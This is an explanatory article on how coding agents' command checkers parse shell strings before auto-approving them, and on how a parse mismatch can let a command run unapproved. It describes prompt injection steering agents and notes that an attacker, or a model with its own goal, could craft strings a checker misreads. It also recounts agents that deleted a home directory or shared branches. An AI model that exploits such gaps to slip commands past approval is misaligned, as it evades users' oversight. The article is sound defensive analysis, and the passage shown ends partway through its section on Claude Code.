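# Auto-approving shell commands from parser output: how a misread command becomes an unauthorised approval

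## What is command auto-approval, and why does it involve a parser?

Command auto-approval is a feature of AI agents that work in a terminal, the text window where a user types commands to a computer. The user gives the agent a task in plain language, such as "find out why the tests fail and fix it", and the agent runs commands to list files, search them, start the test suite or install packages. Many of these agents can show an *approval prompt*, which asks the user whether to run a command. With auto-approval, the command runs without a prompt because a rule or a built-in list already allows it.

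An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a program that turns the text into actions. The program, rather than the model, decides whether to allow a command. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) call this program the harness in *Harness Engineering*. They compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that permissions based on a command's syntax were a recurring pattern. The *checker* is the part of the harness that reads a proposed command and answers allow, ask or deny. Anthropic makes the same distinction between model and program in its permissions documentation for Claude Code, its terminal agent. Written instructions affect what the model tries to do, while Claude Code itself enforces the rules.

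### The path of one command

A *shell*, such as bash, is a program that reads a line of text, works out which programs the line names and with what arguments, and starts them. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who connect Claude to a shell, describes how the model uses one. The model cannot run commands itself, so when a user asks it to run a project's tests, it returns a structured message whose "command" field contains a string, such as `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. The developer's application passes the string to bash, collects the output and sends it back to the model, which either proposes another command or replies in words.

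The checker sits between the model's message and the shell. If no rule covers `npm test`, Claude Code shows the user the command and a short description of it. The user can approve it, reject it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask again about commands beginning with `npm test`. The third option saves a rule in a settings file, so the tests run without a prompt in later sessions in the same repository.

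Developers could give an agent typed tools instead of a shell, such as one function to read a file and another to send a message, each with named fields that software can check easily. Most agents have some of these tools. But as Zhong, Liao and colleagues point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, and agents use the shell for everything else.

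Models also seem to get more done with a shell. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the same workplace tasks with different tools. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, the models scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher with bash alone than with typed tools alone. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, the gain was 5 to 7 points. The models used fewer tokens with bash in every comparison, and adding typed tools alongside it brought no detectable improvement. The gap was widest in software engineering, where shells were already common, but the models scored at least as high with bash alone as with typed tools in every other field tested. This suggests that free-form command strings will spread to more kinds of work.

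Asking the user to approve every command is impractical because one agent session can contain hundreds of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. They probably approve so many partly out of fatigue, and surely also because most of the commands are routine, such as running the tests again. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand to avoid these prompts.

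A newer alternative has a second model act as the reviewer. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make this arrangement, called auto mode, the default for Claude Code on several subscription plans. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, but the other rules still apply before the second model reviews a command. A command that a narrow allow rule covers can therefore run without that review, so a mistake in applying the rule still matters.

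### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code has three kinds of rule. An *allow rule* lets a matching command run without a prompt, an *ask rule* forces a prompt, and a *deny rule* blocks the command. Users write them as patterns. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` is a *prefix rule*, which covers every command that begins with the words `npm test`. Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and some forms of `git`, which normally run without a prompt.

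Rules can conflict, so Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, regardless of how specific each rule is. Anthropic gives the example of a user who denies `aws *`, which covers the whole command-line client for Amazon's cloud, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. The listing stays blocked. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a broad ban with a few exceptions, but it means nobody can weaken a deny rule by adding an allow rule.

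Other products use much the same scheme under different names. In OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for its agent Codex, the decisions are allow, prompt and forbidden, and the most restrictive matching rule applies. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in the editor VS Code, an explicit ask rule overrides any matching allow rule or saved approval. VS Code's settings mark a command as true or false, and a user could easily think false means "block" when it means "ask".

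### Several commands in one string

A *simple command* is one program name with its arguments, such as `npm test`. Agents often send *compound commands*, which join several simple commands with separators. With `&&`, the second command runs only if the first succeeds; with `;`, it runs regardless; and with `|`, it receives the first command's output as input. Anthropic lists `git status && git add . && git commit -m "message"`, which contains three simple commands, as an everyday pattern.

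Mak and colleagues found that the median call on TheAgentCompany, with bash as the only tool, held four commands. About 94% of calls combined commands or used other shell syntax such as loops and redirections. Roughly half contained a pipe, and roughly half contained `&&` or `||`, which runs the second command only if the first fails. These counts are approximate because they come from a heuristic text scan. The median on APEX-Agents was only 1.5, because agents there tended to write longer programs inside a single command. Still, a checker that could handle only one command per string would be of little use on tasks like TheAgentCompany's.

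Comparing a command's raw text with a list of permitted commands does not work. A rule that permits anything beginning with `npm test` would also permit `npm test && git push`, so the agent could publish code under a rule about tests. Requiring the whole string to match exactly prevents this, but almost every string is new, so the user would be prompted for approval nearly every time.

Splitting the string at every separator and comparing the pieces also fails, because a separator can be part of an argument. In `git commit -m "fix login; add test"`, the semicolon belongs to the message, but a program that split there would wrongly find a second command called `add`. Anthropic publishes a short sample check that compares the first word with a list of nine harmless commands and rejects any separator that stands as a word of its own. The check misses a separator with no spaces around it, and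 Anthropic describes it as "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary".

To tell a separator from a character in a message, the checker has to follow the shell's own rules about quotation marks, spaces and special characters. Software that does this is a *parser*: it takes a string and returns its structure according to a grammar, in this case a list of simple commands. The rules then apply to each item on the list. Leaving special cases aside, Anthropic documents a procedure for Claude Code, in the mode where a person reviews, that comes to this:

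1. If any simple command in the string matches a deny rule, refuse the whole string.
2. Otherwise, if any of them matches an ask rule, prompt.
3. Otherwise, if every one of them matches an allow rule or counts as read-only, run the string.
4. Otherwise, prompt.

The words "any" and "every" make the result depend on a complete list. A command missing from the list cannot trigger a refusal in the first step or a prompt in the second, and it cannot prevent approval in the third. Omitting a command therefore makes automatic approval more likely. An invented command, like `add` in the commit message above, usually makes a prompt more likely, since no allow rule is likely to mention it.

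VS Code also matches rules against each subcommand by default. If a user allows `npm run lint` but requires approval for `npm run build`, joining the two with `&&` triggers a prompt. Codex splits a string only if it is a plain chain of words and separators, and treats anything with variables, wildcards or redirections as one command. Claude Code prompts for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, instead of treating it as read-only.

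### Why a proposed command may be unwanted

Command approval matters because agents sometimes propose commands their users don't want, and one reason is plain error. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. In 130 of these, a wrong action by the model was one of the causes. Often the model had the wrong goal or went beyond the task, but in 27 reports it understood the task and used the tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde but didn't mark the tilde as a literal character. The shell reads a bare tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory.

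A well-formed command can still reflect an error of judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

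The other reason is *prompt injection*, in which text in a file, web page or tool result steers an agent away from its user's wishes. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the files it opens as one body of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within that text. An agent that reads a project's notes to learn how to build the project may therefore follow an instruction that a stranger left in them.

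Injection figured in 21 of the 290 reports. That count does not show how common injection is, because the reports cover only what people noticed and chose to publish, and a successful theft of credentials may go unnoticed. A mistaken agent produces a string that the checker misreads only by chance, whereas an attacker can look for such a string in advance and plant it. A parser that handles nearly all ordinary commands correctly may therefore be good enough against accidents and still offer little protection against injection. Anthropic names another possible source of unwanted commands, a model that pursues a goal of its own. When it introduced auto mode, the company said it did not see this in practice. Such a model could also choose its strings deliberately.

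### One string, two readings

Once the parser has produced its list and the rules have approved every item, one might expect the agent to run the list. It generally runs the original string. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, examined eight production coding agents, among them Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, and found that all eight hand the approved text to a system shell, which parses it again from the beginning. Li calls the design a parse-then-shell gate. For a string *s*, the checker computes

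decision(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*)),

where the decision is allow, ask or deny. If it is allow, the shell receives *s*. It never receives parse(*s*), the list on which the decision rests.

The checker and the shell read the same string separately, and nothing in the design forces them to agree. A *parse mismatch* is any difference between the commands the checker finds and those the shell runs. When one occurs, the checker can apply sensible rules correctly and still approve a different set of commands from the one that runs. Microsoft calls its command matching "best effort". Both Microsoft and Anthropic refer users who need firm limits on file and network access to a sandbox, which the operating system enforces regardless of how the command is written.

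Whether the parse is right and whether the command runs at once are separate matters, which gives four cases.

| | The command runs without a prompt | The user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **The parse is right** | Auto-approval works as the rules specify | The user decides, as the rules specify |
| **The parse is wrong** | Possible unauthorised approval | Possible needless prompt |

An *unauthorised approval* is a command that runs without a prompt although no rule or person permitted it. A *needless prompt* is a prompt for a command that the rules were meant to permit. Both entries in the lower row say "possible" because a misreading does not always change the outcome. The rules may allow the command the checker overlooked, or the correct reading may also have called for a prompt. Refusals belong in the right-hand column because a refused command also does not run on the checker's decision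 alone. The upper left case is not always safe, because a rule can permit a program that does more than the rule's author realised.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A needless prompt interrupts the user, who can complain about it or write another rule. An unauthorised approval produces no prompt, so the user may learn of it only from what the command did.

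## What does a shell do with a string before it runs anything?

A shell goes through several steps between receiving a string and starting a program, and the words the program finally receives can differ a good deal from the words in the string. POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems, defines a core shell language that bash and many other shells mostly follow. In the current edition, from The Open Group (2024), the steps run in this order:

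1. Read the input.
2. Split it into *tokens*, which are either words or operators such as `&&` and `>`.
3. Group the tokens into simple commands and the structures that join them.
4. Carry out *expansion*, which replaces parts of words, such as variables and wildcards, with other text.
5. Carry out *redirection*, which connects a command's input or output to a file.
6. Find the program and start it with its argument list.

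GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the bash manual, gives much the same order.

### One command from string to argument list

Suppose the current directory contains a folder called `notes`, which holds `april.txt`, `may.txt` and `plan.md`, and a variable named `dir` has the value `notes`. An agent sends this string:

```
grep -n "fix; later" $dir/*.txt > hits.log && echo done
```

The program `grep` searches files for a phrase, and `-n` adds line numbers. The results go into a file, and if there are any, `echo` prints "done".

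The shell finds the tokens by reading the string one character at a time. A space normally ends a word, and `>` or `&` normally begins an operator. Quotation marks prevent both, so `"fix; later"` stays one word despite its semicolon and space. This produces seven words and two operators, nine tokens in all. The third word still includes its quotation marks, and `$dir` is unchanged because the shell substitutes nothing at this stage.

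Next the shell works out how the tokens fit together. The `&&` divides the string into two simple commands, and the `>` makes `hits.log` the destination for the first command's output. The word `done` is a *reserved word*, part of the shell's own grammar, that marks the end of a loop. It has that role only where a command could begin, so the final `done`, which comes after `echo`, is an ordinary argument.

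The shell then expands the words of the first command in four stages. First, it expands tildes, variables, embedded commands and arithmetic, which turns `$dir/*.txt` into `notes/*.txt`. Second, it breaks up the results of unquoted expansions, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks (*field splitting*, or word splitting). The value `notes` contains none of these characters, so the word stays whole. Third, it replaces the wildcard pattern with the names of the two matching files, so one word becomes two. Last, it removes the quotation marks around `fix; later`.

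The shell handles redirection next. It opens `hits.log`, creating the file if it doesn't exist and normally emptying it if it does. This happens before `grep` starts, so the old contents are gone even if the search finds nothing. Neither the `>` nor the file name goes into the argument list.

The name `grep` contains no slash, so the shell has to look for the program. It checks its own built-in commands and any functions the user has defined, and otherwise searches a list of directories stored in a variable called `PATH`. On most systems it finds `/usr/bin/grep` and starts it with these arguments, where by convention item 0 is the program's own name:

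| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | `grep` |
| 1 | `-n` |
| 2 | `fix; later` |
| 3 | `notes/april.txt` |
| 4 | `notes/may.txt` |

If `grep` finds the phrase, it exits with a success code. The shell expands the second command only after receiving that code, then runs `echo` with the single argument `done`.

### How context changes the meaning of a character

Single quotes make everything between them literal, but inside double quotes the dollar sign, the backquote and the backslash keep special meanings. So `echo '$(date)'` prints the seven characters `$(date)`, while `echo "$(date)"` runs the program `date` and prints the current date and time. This is called *command substitution*, in which the shell runs one command and puts its output into another. The double-quoted example contains two simple commands, `echo` and `date`, with no separator between them, and software that treated everything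 in quotation marks as plain text would find only `echo`.

A backslash can change whether a command writes to a file. In The Open Group's examples, `echo \2>a` writes the character 2 into a file named `a`, while `echo 2\>a` prints `2>a` on the screen and creates no file. Without a backslash, `echo 2>a` sends any errors to `a` and prints an empty line on the screen, because a digit directly before `>` selects an output channel and channel 2 is for error messages.

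Position matters as well. As Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, point out, `ls foo #bar` ends in a comment, which the shell ignores, but in `ls foo#bar` the same character is part of a file name. They also give a loop that looks like nonsense and is valid:

```
for do in for do in echo done; do echo $do; done
```

The loop variable is named `do`, and it takes the values `for`, `do`, `in`, `echo` and `done` in turn. The shell treats a word like `do` as grammar or data depending on where it appears.

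*Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) gives a more everyday example. In `CC=gcc make`, the first word sets a variable for the program `make`, but in `make CC=cc`, a word of the same form is an argument because it comes after the program name. A checker therefore can't assume that the first word of a simple command names the program.

Expansion can change what a command does in ways that aren't visible in the string. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) gives the example of a directory with three files, `a`, `b` and `c`, and a variable `x` with the value `a b`. The command `ls $x` lists two files, because the shell splits the value at the space. `ls "$x"` fails, because the quotes prevent the split and no file is named `a b`. The effect of a wildcard depends on the directory. `echo a*` prints the names of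 all the files there that begin with "a", so the same command can print six names in one directory and one in another. Quoting the pattern prevents this expansion, so `echo "a*"` prints `a*` in any directory.

### Static and run-time meaning

Some facts about a command are *static*, meaning software can work them out from the text without running anything. Others depend on the machine's state when the command runs. For the `grep` example, they divide as follows.

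| Fact about the command | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Which characters are inside quotation marks | The text |
| Where each simple command begins and ends | The text, unless an alias changes it |
| What `$dir` stands for | Variables set earlier |
| Which files `*.txt` matches | The files present when the shell expands the word |
| Which program `grep` starts | Aliases, functions and the directories in `PATH` |
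| Whether `echo done` runs | Whether `grep` succeeds |

The boundaries between commands are relatively easy to find because the shell looks for separators before it substitutes variables. If `x` has the value `a; b`, then `echo $x` prints `a; b` and doesn't start a second command. The built-in command `eval` is an exception because it joins its arguments into a new string and puts that string through the whole process again, so a semicolon from a variable can become a separator.

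The name of the program is less certain than the boundaries. Under POSIX, the shell looks in a simple command for the first word that isn't part of an assignment or a redirection, and expands it. If that word expands to nothing, the shell moves on to the next one. `$tool ls` therefore runs `ls` when `tool` is empty, and otherwise runs whatever program `tool` names, with `ls` as an argument. A variable can also determine whether a command runs. In The Open Group's example `${x:-$(ls)}`, the shell runs `ls` only if `x` is unset or empty.

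Greenberg and Blatt recall a script from the games platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because of a mistake about expansion. The script deleted everything under a directory whose path began with a variable. When the variable was empty, the path expanded to the root of the file system. The command's text was the same on machines where it worked as intended.

Jeannerod and colleagues offer a rough measure of how much the text usually reveals. They studied the scripts that Debian, a Linux distribution, runs when it installs or removes software, and found 3,564 `for` loops. Of these, 1,147 looped over a list containing a variable, 213 over one with a command substitution and 126 over one with a wildcard. In the remaining loops, at least 2,078 and more than half the total, the script listed every item explicitly. Agents' commands may differ, since agents often explore projects whose contents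 they don't yet know, and wildcards are useful for that.

All of this also depends on which shell receives the string. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) explains that most shells add their own variants and extensions to the POSIX core. The standard also has deliberate gaps. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places in the previous edition where some relevant behaviour is "unspecified" and 17 where it is "undefined". Shells can therefore interpret the same text differently. *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts* (Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) gives an artificial test expression, `[ -a -a -a -a -a ]`, that is true in dash, a small shell that Debian uses for system scripts, and false in bash.

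Some of the differences affect ordinary commands, so a parse can be correct for one shell and wrong for another. Zsh, the default shell on macOS, doesn't split unquoted variables unless the user turns that on, so if `x` is `a b`, `ls $x` looks for a single file named `a b`. PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, isn't a POSIX shell and has its own grammar, in which a backquote makes the next character literal instead of beginning a command substitution as it does in bash.

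### Why no static parser can handle every script

When a shell reads a script, POSIX requires it to run each complete command before it splits the next one into tokens. An earlier command can therefore change how the shell reads a later one. In most programming languages, by contrast, a parser can read a whole file before any of it runs.

An *alias* can cause such a change. It is a short name that the shell replaces with other text, and the shell then treats the replacement as if it had been in the input from the start. Because this happens before the shell works out the grammar, an alias can alter the structure of a line as well as its words. Jeannerod and colleagues use this script:

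```
if ./foo; then
  alias x="ls"
else
  alias x=""
fi
x for i in a b; do echo $i; done
```

If the program `./foo` succeeds, the last line begins with `ls for i in a b`. Here `for` is just an argument to `ls`, and the `do` that follows is a syntax error. If `./foo` fails, `x` disappears and the line is a normal loop. Since `./foo` could be any program, a parser that always found the right structure without running the script would have to predict whether any given program will succeed. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can do this for all programs, so parsing unrestricted shell scripts is *undecidable*.

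Andy Chu, who develops a shell called OSH, reached the same conclusion about bash by another route in Oils' *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016). Bash has indexed arrays, which number their elements, and associative arrays, which label them with strings. Chu's example is one line:

```
array[X=b+2*3]=c
```

Suppose `b` is 1. If the array is indexed, bash evaluates the text in brackets as arithmetic. It calculates `b+2*3` as 7, stores 7 in `X`, and sets element 7 of the array to `c`. If the array is associative, bash uses `X=b+2*3` as a key and doesn't change `X`. A script can choose the array's type while it runs, based on the result of any program, so the rest of the argument is the same as for aliases.

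Chu calls this the only construct in bash that can't be parsed in advance. That seems too strong, because the alias example also works in bash when aliases are on, and the essay doesn't discuss aliases. Standard POSIX shells don't have the array problem because they lack such arrays. For OSH, Chu makes the language slightly stricter by requiring programmers to put quotation marks around a string used as a label.

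Both arguments prove that no static parser can return the right structure for every script. They don't rule out a parser that is right whenever it answers and reports "unknown" for the rest. Nor do they show that typical commands are hard to parse. `npm test && git push` contains the same two simple commands whatever the files and variables are, as long as no alias interferes. The difficulty also disappears once the state is known. When the shell reaches the last line of the script above, it already has the alias, so it can parse the line.

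I expect aliases to matter less for agents than they do in the theory, because a new shell doesn't inherit aliases from the one that started it, and bash ignores aliases in non-interactive use unless an option turns them on. I expect wildcards to matter more. A parser can handle `ls *.txt`, but it can't list the files that the pattern refers to without looking at the directory.

### Morbig and Smoosh

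*Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) presents a static parser for shell scripts. The researchers wanted to check Debian's installation scripts for errors, because those scripts run with full administrator rights, and they first needed a reliable description of each script's structure. Existing parsers were hard to compare with the shell standard. Dash's parser consisted of 1,569 lines of handwritten code, and bash's added about 5,000 lines of handwritten code to a grammar quite different from the standard's.

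Morbig instead uses the grammar rules copied from the standard. The version Jeannerod and colleagues described adds about 250 lines of code for the shell's peculiarities. Most parsers split the text into tokens first and look for structure afterwards. In Morbig the two steps exchange information, because whether `for` is a reserved word depends on where it appears. Morbig first tries it as a reserved word and, if that leads to a syntax error, treats it as an ordinary word. It deals with undecidability by limiting what it accepts. According to Debian's manual page, *morbig(1)*, Morbig carries out alias definitions only at the top level of a script, outside conditionals and loops. Jeannerod and colleagues note that this restriction makes the problem decidable again.

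The restriction caused almost no problems with real scripts. In their 2017 test, the parser accepted 31,484 of 31,521 scripts (99.88%) and averaged 12 milliseconds per script. The collection contained only two uses of `alias`, both at the top level, and 42 uses of `eval` across 30 files.

That success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It counts scripts the parser accepted, and the researchers point out that a parser can accept a script and still get its structure wrong. The scripts may also be rather alike. In a similar collection from 2018, Jeannerod and Treinen found that only 10,737 of 31,302 were even partly written by hand. Nobody had written the scripts to confuse a parser, as an attacker might. Régis-Gianas and Treinen asked in their talk whether they trusted Morbig and answered "Of course NO!", even though by May 2018 it could parse all 31,521 scripts.

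Greenberg and Blatt's Smoosh covers what happens after parsing. It is a mathematical description of how a POSIX shell expands and runs commands, and it also works as a shell, so they could test it against the standard and other shells. Smoosh passed every part of the official POSIX test suite that doesn't depend on language and regional settings. Across three test suites, it followed the standard more closely than the seven shells they compared it with, including bash, dash and zsh. They also found bugs in four of those shells, in the standard and in its official tests.

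Even so, Smoosh uses dash's parser, which lacks common extensions such as bash's `[[` test. The one bug that the Modernish test suite found in Smoosh came from that parser. Where the standard permits several behaviours, Smoosh implements only one, so it can't represent every shell.

Greenberg and Blatt also built a tool that uses Smoosh to show each step of expansion and execution in a simulated system. Given a description of the files and variables, such a tool can trace how `$dir/*.txt` turns into two file names. It can't run external programs, so the trace wouldn't show what `grep` does with them.

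## How do approval systems extract commands from the string?

Three kinds of software can find the commands in a string. *Text patterns* search it for particular sequences of characters. *Tokenisers* break it into words and operators. Parsers that build a *syntax tree* also record how the words and operators fit together. Li examined the November 2026 versions of eight coding agents, and six of them built syntax trees. Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Qwen Code used tree-sitter, a library for building such trees, and Continue used a handwritten parser. Roo Code used a tokeniser, shell-quote, with some rewriting of its own, and Cline used a guard made of patterns and tokens.

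Two agents that use the same parser can produce different lists of commands. Their developers also decide which shell features to accept, what to remove before matching, and whether a rule applies to a program's name, its argument list or the command's text.

### Text patterns

The usual notation for a text pattern is the *regular expression*, in which `^` marks the start of the text and `\b` marks the edge of a word. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses regular expressions for its permission rules. Zed's *Tool Permissions* gives the example `\brm\b`, which matches the deletion command `rm` but not the word "storm".

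A pattern match checks whether a string fits a pattern, without identifying the program or its arguments. It also ignores quotation marks unless the pattern accounts for them. For example, `\brm\b` matches both `rm notes.txt` and `git commit -m "explain rm"`, where the word is part of a message. In a deny rule, this mistake blocks a harmless commit, but the same kind of mistake in an allow rule is worse because it can approve a command the rule wasn't meant to cover.

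A more elaborate pattern could account for quotation marks, but shell commands can also contain other commands, as in `echo "$(date)"`, which can themselves contain more. A regular expression in the strict sense can't pair up brackets that may be nested to any depth. *Bashxtract API*, the documentation for part of an open-source library that checks commands from language models, describes matching bash this way as "notoriously tricky". The library uses an existing shell parser, shfmt, and collects the commands from the syntax tree that shfmt produces.

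Patterns work better as an extra check on the whole line. In VS Code, a user can require confirmation whenever the line contains `--fix`, an option that makes many code-checking tools rewrite files. Zed has a few built-in rules against recursively deleting important directories, such as the user's home directory. It applies them to both the raw string and each command its parser finds, so the raw-string check could still catch a deletion the parser missed.

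### Tokenisers

A tokeniser does roughly what the shell does in its second step, and returns a flat list. Python's *shlex*, the documentation for a module in the language's standard library, shows what such a list looks like. If the module splits only at spaces, `a && b; c` becomes:

```
['a', '&&', 'b;', 'c']
```

The semicolon is still attached to `b`, so software looking for `;` as a separate item would miss it. An option named `punctuation_chars` separates the two:

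```
['a', '&&', 'b', ';', 'c']
```

With `punctuation_chars` enabled, Python's `shlex` returns any run of shell punctuation as one token, even `>>>`, which shells may not recognise. Python's documentation says this falls "short of a full parser for shells" and leaves error checking to the developer.

Even the better list loses information, because in its shell-like mode shlex removes quotation marks. Consider two commands:

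```
echo ";" date
echo ; date
```

`echo ";" date` prints `; date`, while `echo ; date` prints an empty line and then runs `date`. shlex returns `echo`, `;` and `date` for both, so a checker can't tell from the list whether the semicolon separates two commands. It is safer to assume that it does, although the checker will then treat `date` as a command even when the semicolon was only text.

The JavaScript library shell-quote avoids this problem by returning operators as objects and ordinary words as strings. Its documentation gives this output for `beep || boop > /byte`:

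```
[ 'beep', { op: '||' }, 'boop', { op: '>' }, '/byte' ]
```

Comments and wildcard patterns also come back as objects. The library also expands variables, replacing one such as `$dir` with a value that the caller supplies, or with an empty string if there is none. A checker that supplied no values would therefore have no record of the variable. To prevent this, the caller can pass a function that returns an object, which marks the variable's place in the list. The library doesn't interpret command substitution or arithmetic.

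The checker still has to turn the flat list into commands. The simplest method is to start a new command after each separator and treat the command's first word as the program. This works for `npm test && git status`, but it goes wrong when a command begins with a variable assignment or the string contains a loop. To handle those cases, developers have to add rules that amount to part of a parser.

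### Syntax trees

Tree-sitter takes a grammar for a particular language and produces a tree of the text. The grammar for bash is a separate package, tree-sitter-bash. For `git commit -m "fix login; add test" && git status`, the tree looks roughly like this:

```
program
  list
    command
      name: git
      arguments: commit, -m, "fix login; add test"
    &&
    command
      name: git
      arguments: status
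```

The semicolon is part of a string inside the commit command, so the checker needs no rule about semicolons. To extract the commands, it visits every part of the tree (every *node*) and collects those of type "command". This also finds nested commands. In `echo "$(date)"`, the node for `date` is inside the node for the quoted string, which is inside the node for `echo`.

The syntax tree describes the text as written, so variables are not expanded and arguments keep their quotation marks. Developers have to decide how the checker should handle variables and quotation marks before it compares an argument with a rule.

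Tree-sitter can return a tree even for a string that doesn't fit the grammar. According to Tree-sitter's *Query Syntax*, text that the parser doesn't recognise becomes an ERROR node. The parser can sometimes repair the structure instead, by inserting a token that isn't in the text. This token becomes a MISSING node, which looks like an ordinary node but has no width. A search for ERROR nodes doesn't find MISSING ones, so a checker that ran only that search could accept a repaired tree as a clean one.

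A single check can detect both ERROR and MISSING nodes. R Documentation's *Node metadata*, which describes tree-sitter's R interface, explains that `node_has_error()` is true if a node is an ERROR or has any ERROR or MISSING node beneath it. The sample code in Tree-sitter's *Crate tree_sitter_bash* runs the equivalent check on the root, which covers the whole tree. A developer has to remember to include this check, because a program that only collects command nodes will still run on a tree with errors and may return an incomplete list.

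As with Morbig, tree-sitter can produce a tree without errors that still has the wrong structure, because its bash grammar is separate from bash's own parser.

### GitHub's algorithm for finding program names

Some checkers use a small handwritten parser, and GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes one in full. The parser belongs to the permission handler for the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building GitHub's Copilot agent into other software. Version 1.1.0 of the specification, a draft from July 2026, records how the parser already behaved in production. The parser works in three stages and returns only program names, without arguments.

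The first stage splits the string into segments. The splitter reads from left to right and is always in one of four states:

| State | How the splitter enters it | Do separators split the string? |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | At the start, or when a quoted or embedded part ends | Yes |
| In single quotes | At `'` | No |
| In double quotes | At `"` | No |
| In a subshell | At `$(` | No |

In the subshell state, the splitter counts open brackets and returns to the top level only when the outermost one closes. At the top level, it splits at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks, unless a backslash directly before the line break continues the line. It then trims the spaces from each segment and discards empty ones.

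The second stage looks for a program name in each segment:

1. Remove any variable assignments from the front, such as `CI=true`.
2. If the next token is a redirection, return no name.
3. If it is `!`, `{` or `}`, skip it and start again with the rest of the segment.
4. If it is `then`, `else`, `elif` or `do`, skip it and carry on.
5. If it is another of the shell's structural keywords, such as `for`, `if` or `done`, return no name.
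6. Otherwise, return the token.

The third stage drops the segments that had no name, removes repeated names and keeps the rest in order of first appearance.

Suppose an agent sends this string:

```
CI=true npm test; git commit -m "fix login; add test"; git status
```

The splitter starts at the top level and splits at the first semicolon. The opening quotation mark puts it into the double-quote state, where it ignores the semicolon in the message. After the closing quotation mark, it returns to the top level and splits at the last semicolon. The three segments yield `npm`, `git` and `git`, so the final list, with the duplicate removed, is `npm`, `git`.

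The keyword rules handle strings such as `for f in a b; do echo "$f"; done`, whose segments begin with `for`, `do` and `done`. Only the `do` segment yields a name, `echo`, which is the only program the loop runs. The parser returns names as written, so the list for `$tool ls` contains `$tool`, whatever program the variable stands for.

What the permission handler does next depends on how many names it receives:

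| Names in the list | What the handler does |
|---|---|
| None | Allows the string only if a rule containing a space matches it exactly, and otherwise denies it |
| One | Applies the normal rules for a single command, including exact rules such as `ls /tmp` |
| Several | Requires every name to satisfy a rule about program names |

The handler ignores the arguments in a compound command, so a user who wants `npm test && git status` to run automatically has to allow `npm` and `git` as whole programs. Those rules also cover `npm publish && git push`. The handler also removes repeated names, which has a smaller effect. It reduces `ls /tmp; ls /var` to one name and treats the string as a single command, but an exact rule for `ls /tmp` doesn't match because the handler compares the rule with the full string.

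The parser has no equivalent of tree-sitter's error check. GitHub requires it to return a list for any input and never to crash, even if a quotation mark is unmatched. The handler can check whether the list is empty, but it can't determine from the list alone whether the string was malformed. The specification also requires the handler to deny ambiguous input, so the handler would need another way to detect it.

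GitHub requires anyone who implements the algorithm to run at least 15 tests, plus several checks on altered inputs. For example, putting a variable assignment before a command or a redirection after it must not change the program name. These tests compare the parser with the specification or with other versions of itself, and none requires running the string in bash. Because the specification was based on the parser's existing behaviour, a mistake in that behaviour could pass every test. GitHub warns developers never to treat the parser's output as proof that a command is safe or permitted.

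### Codex

Codex keeps each command's arguments but splits far fewer strings. It starts with an argument list like the one the shell passes to a program. For a shell command, the list typically contains `bash`, the option `-lc` and the whole script as one item. Codex recognises this form and its `sh` and `zsh` equivalents, and tries to split the script into a separate argument list for each command.

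According to OpenAI, Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. Codex parses such a script with tree-sitter and checks each command against the rules. If the script contains anything more complicated, such as command substitution or a loop, Codex applies the rules to the original three-item list of shell, flag and script.

The restriction removes most of the difficulties of expansion because, without variables, substitutions or wildcards, the words in the script are nearly the words the program will receive. But if a script also redirects its output, the list begins with `bash`, so a rule about `npm test` has no effect, and neither does a rule that forbids a command inside the script. The outcome then depends on Codex's other controls, including its sandbox.

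A Codex rule is a list of words. The rule `["gh", "pr", "view"]`, for GitHub's command-line client, matches `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed change to a project. It doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option comes before `view`. A position in a rule can hold alternatives, such as `view` or `list`. Because the rule compares whole words, a rule about `ls` can't match `lsof`, a different program.

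Users can attach examples that a rule should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests these when it loads the rules. The command `codex execpolicy check` reports which rules match a given command and the strictest decision. Both help find mistakes in a rule, but they can't show whether the shell would read a script the same way as Codex does.

### Claude Code

Claude Code accepts more of the shell's language and runs more checks to compensate. It recognises seven command separators, including `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|` and line breaks. Deny and ask rules also apply to commands inside loops, subshells and substitutions. For example, if a user requires a prompt for `git clean`, which deletes files that git doesn't track, `echo "$(git clean -f)"` also triggers the prompt.

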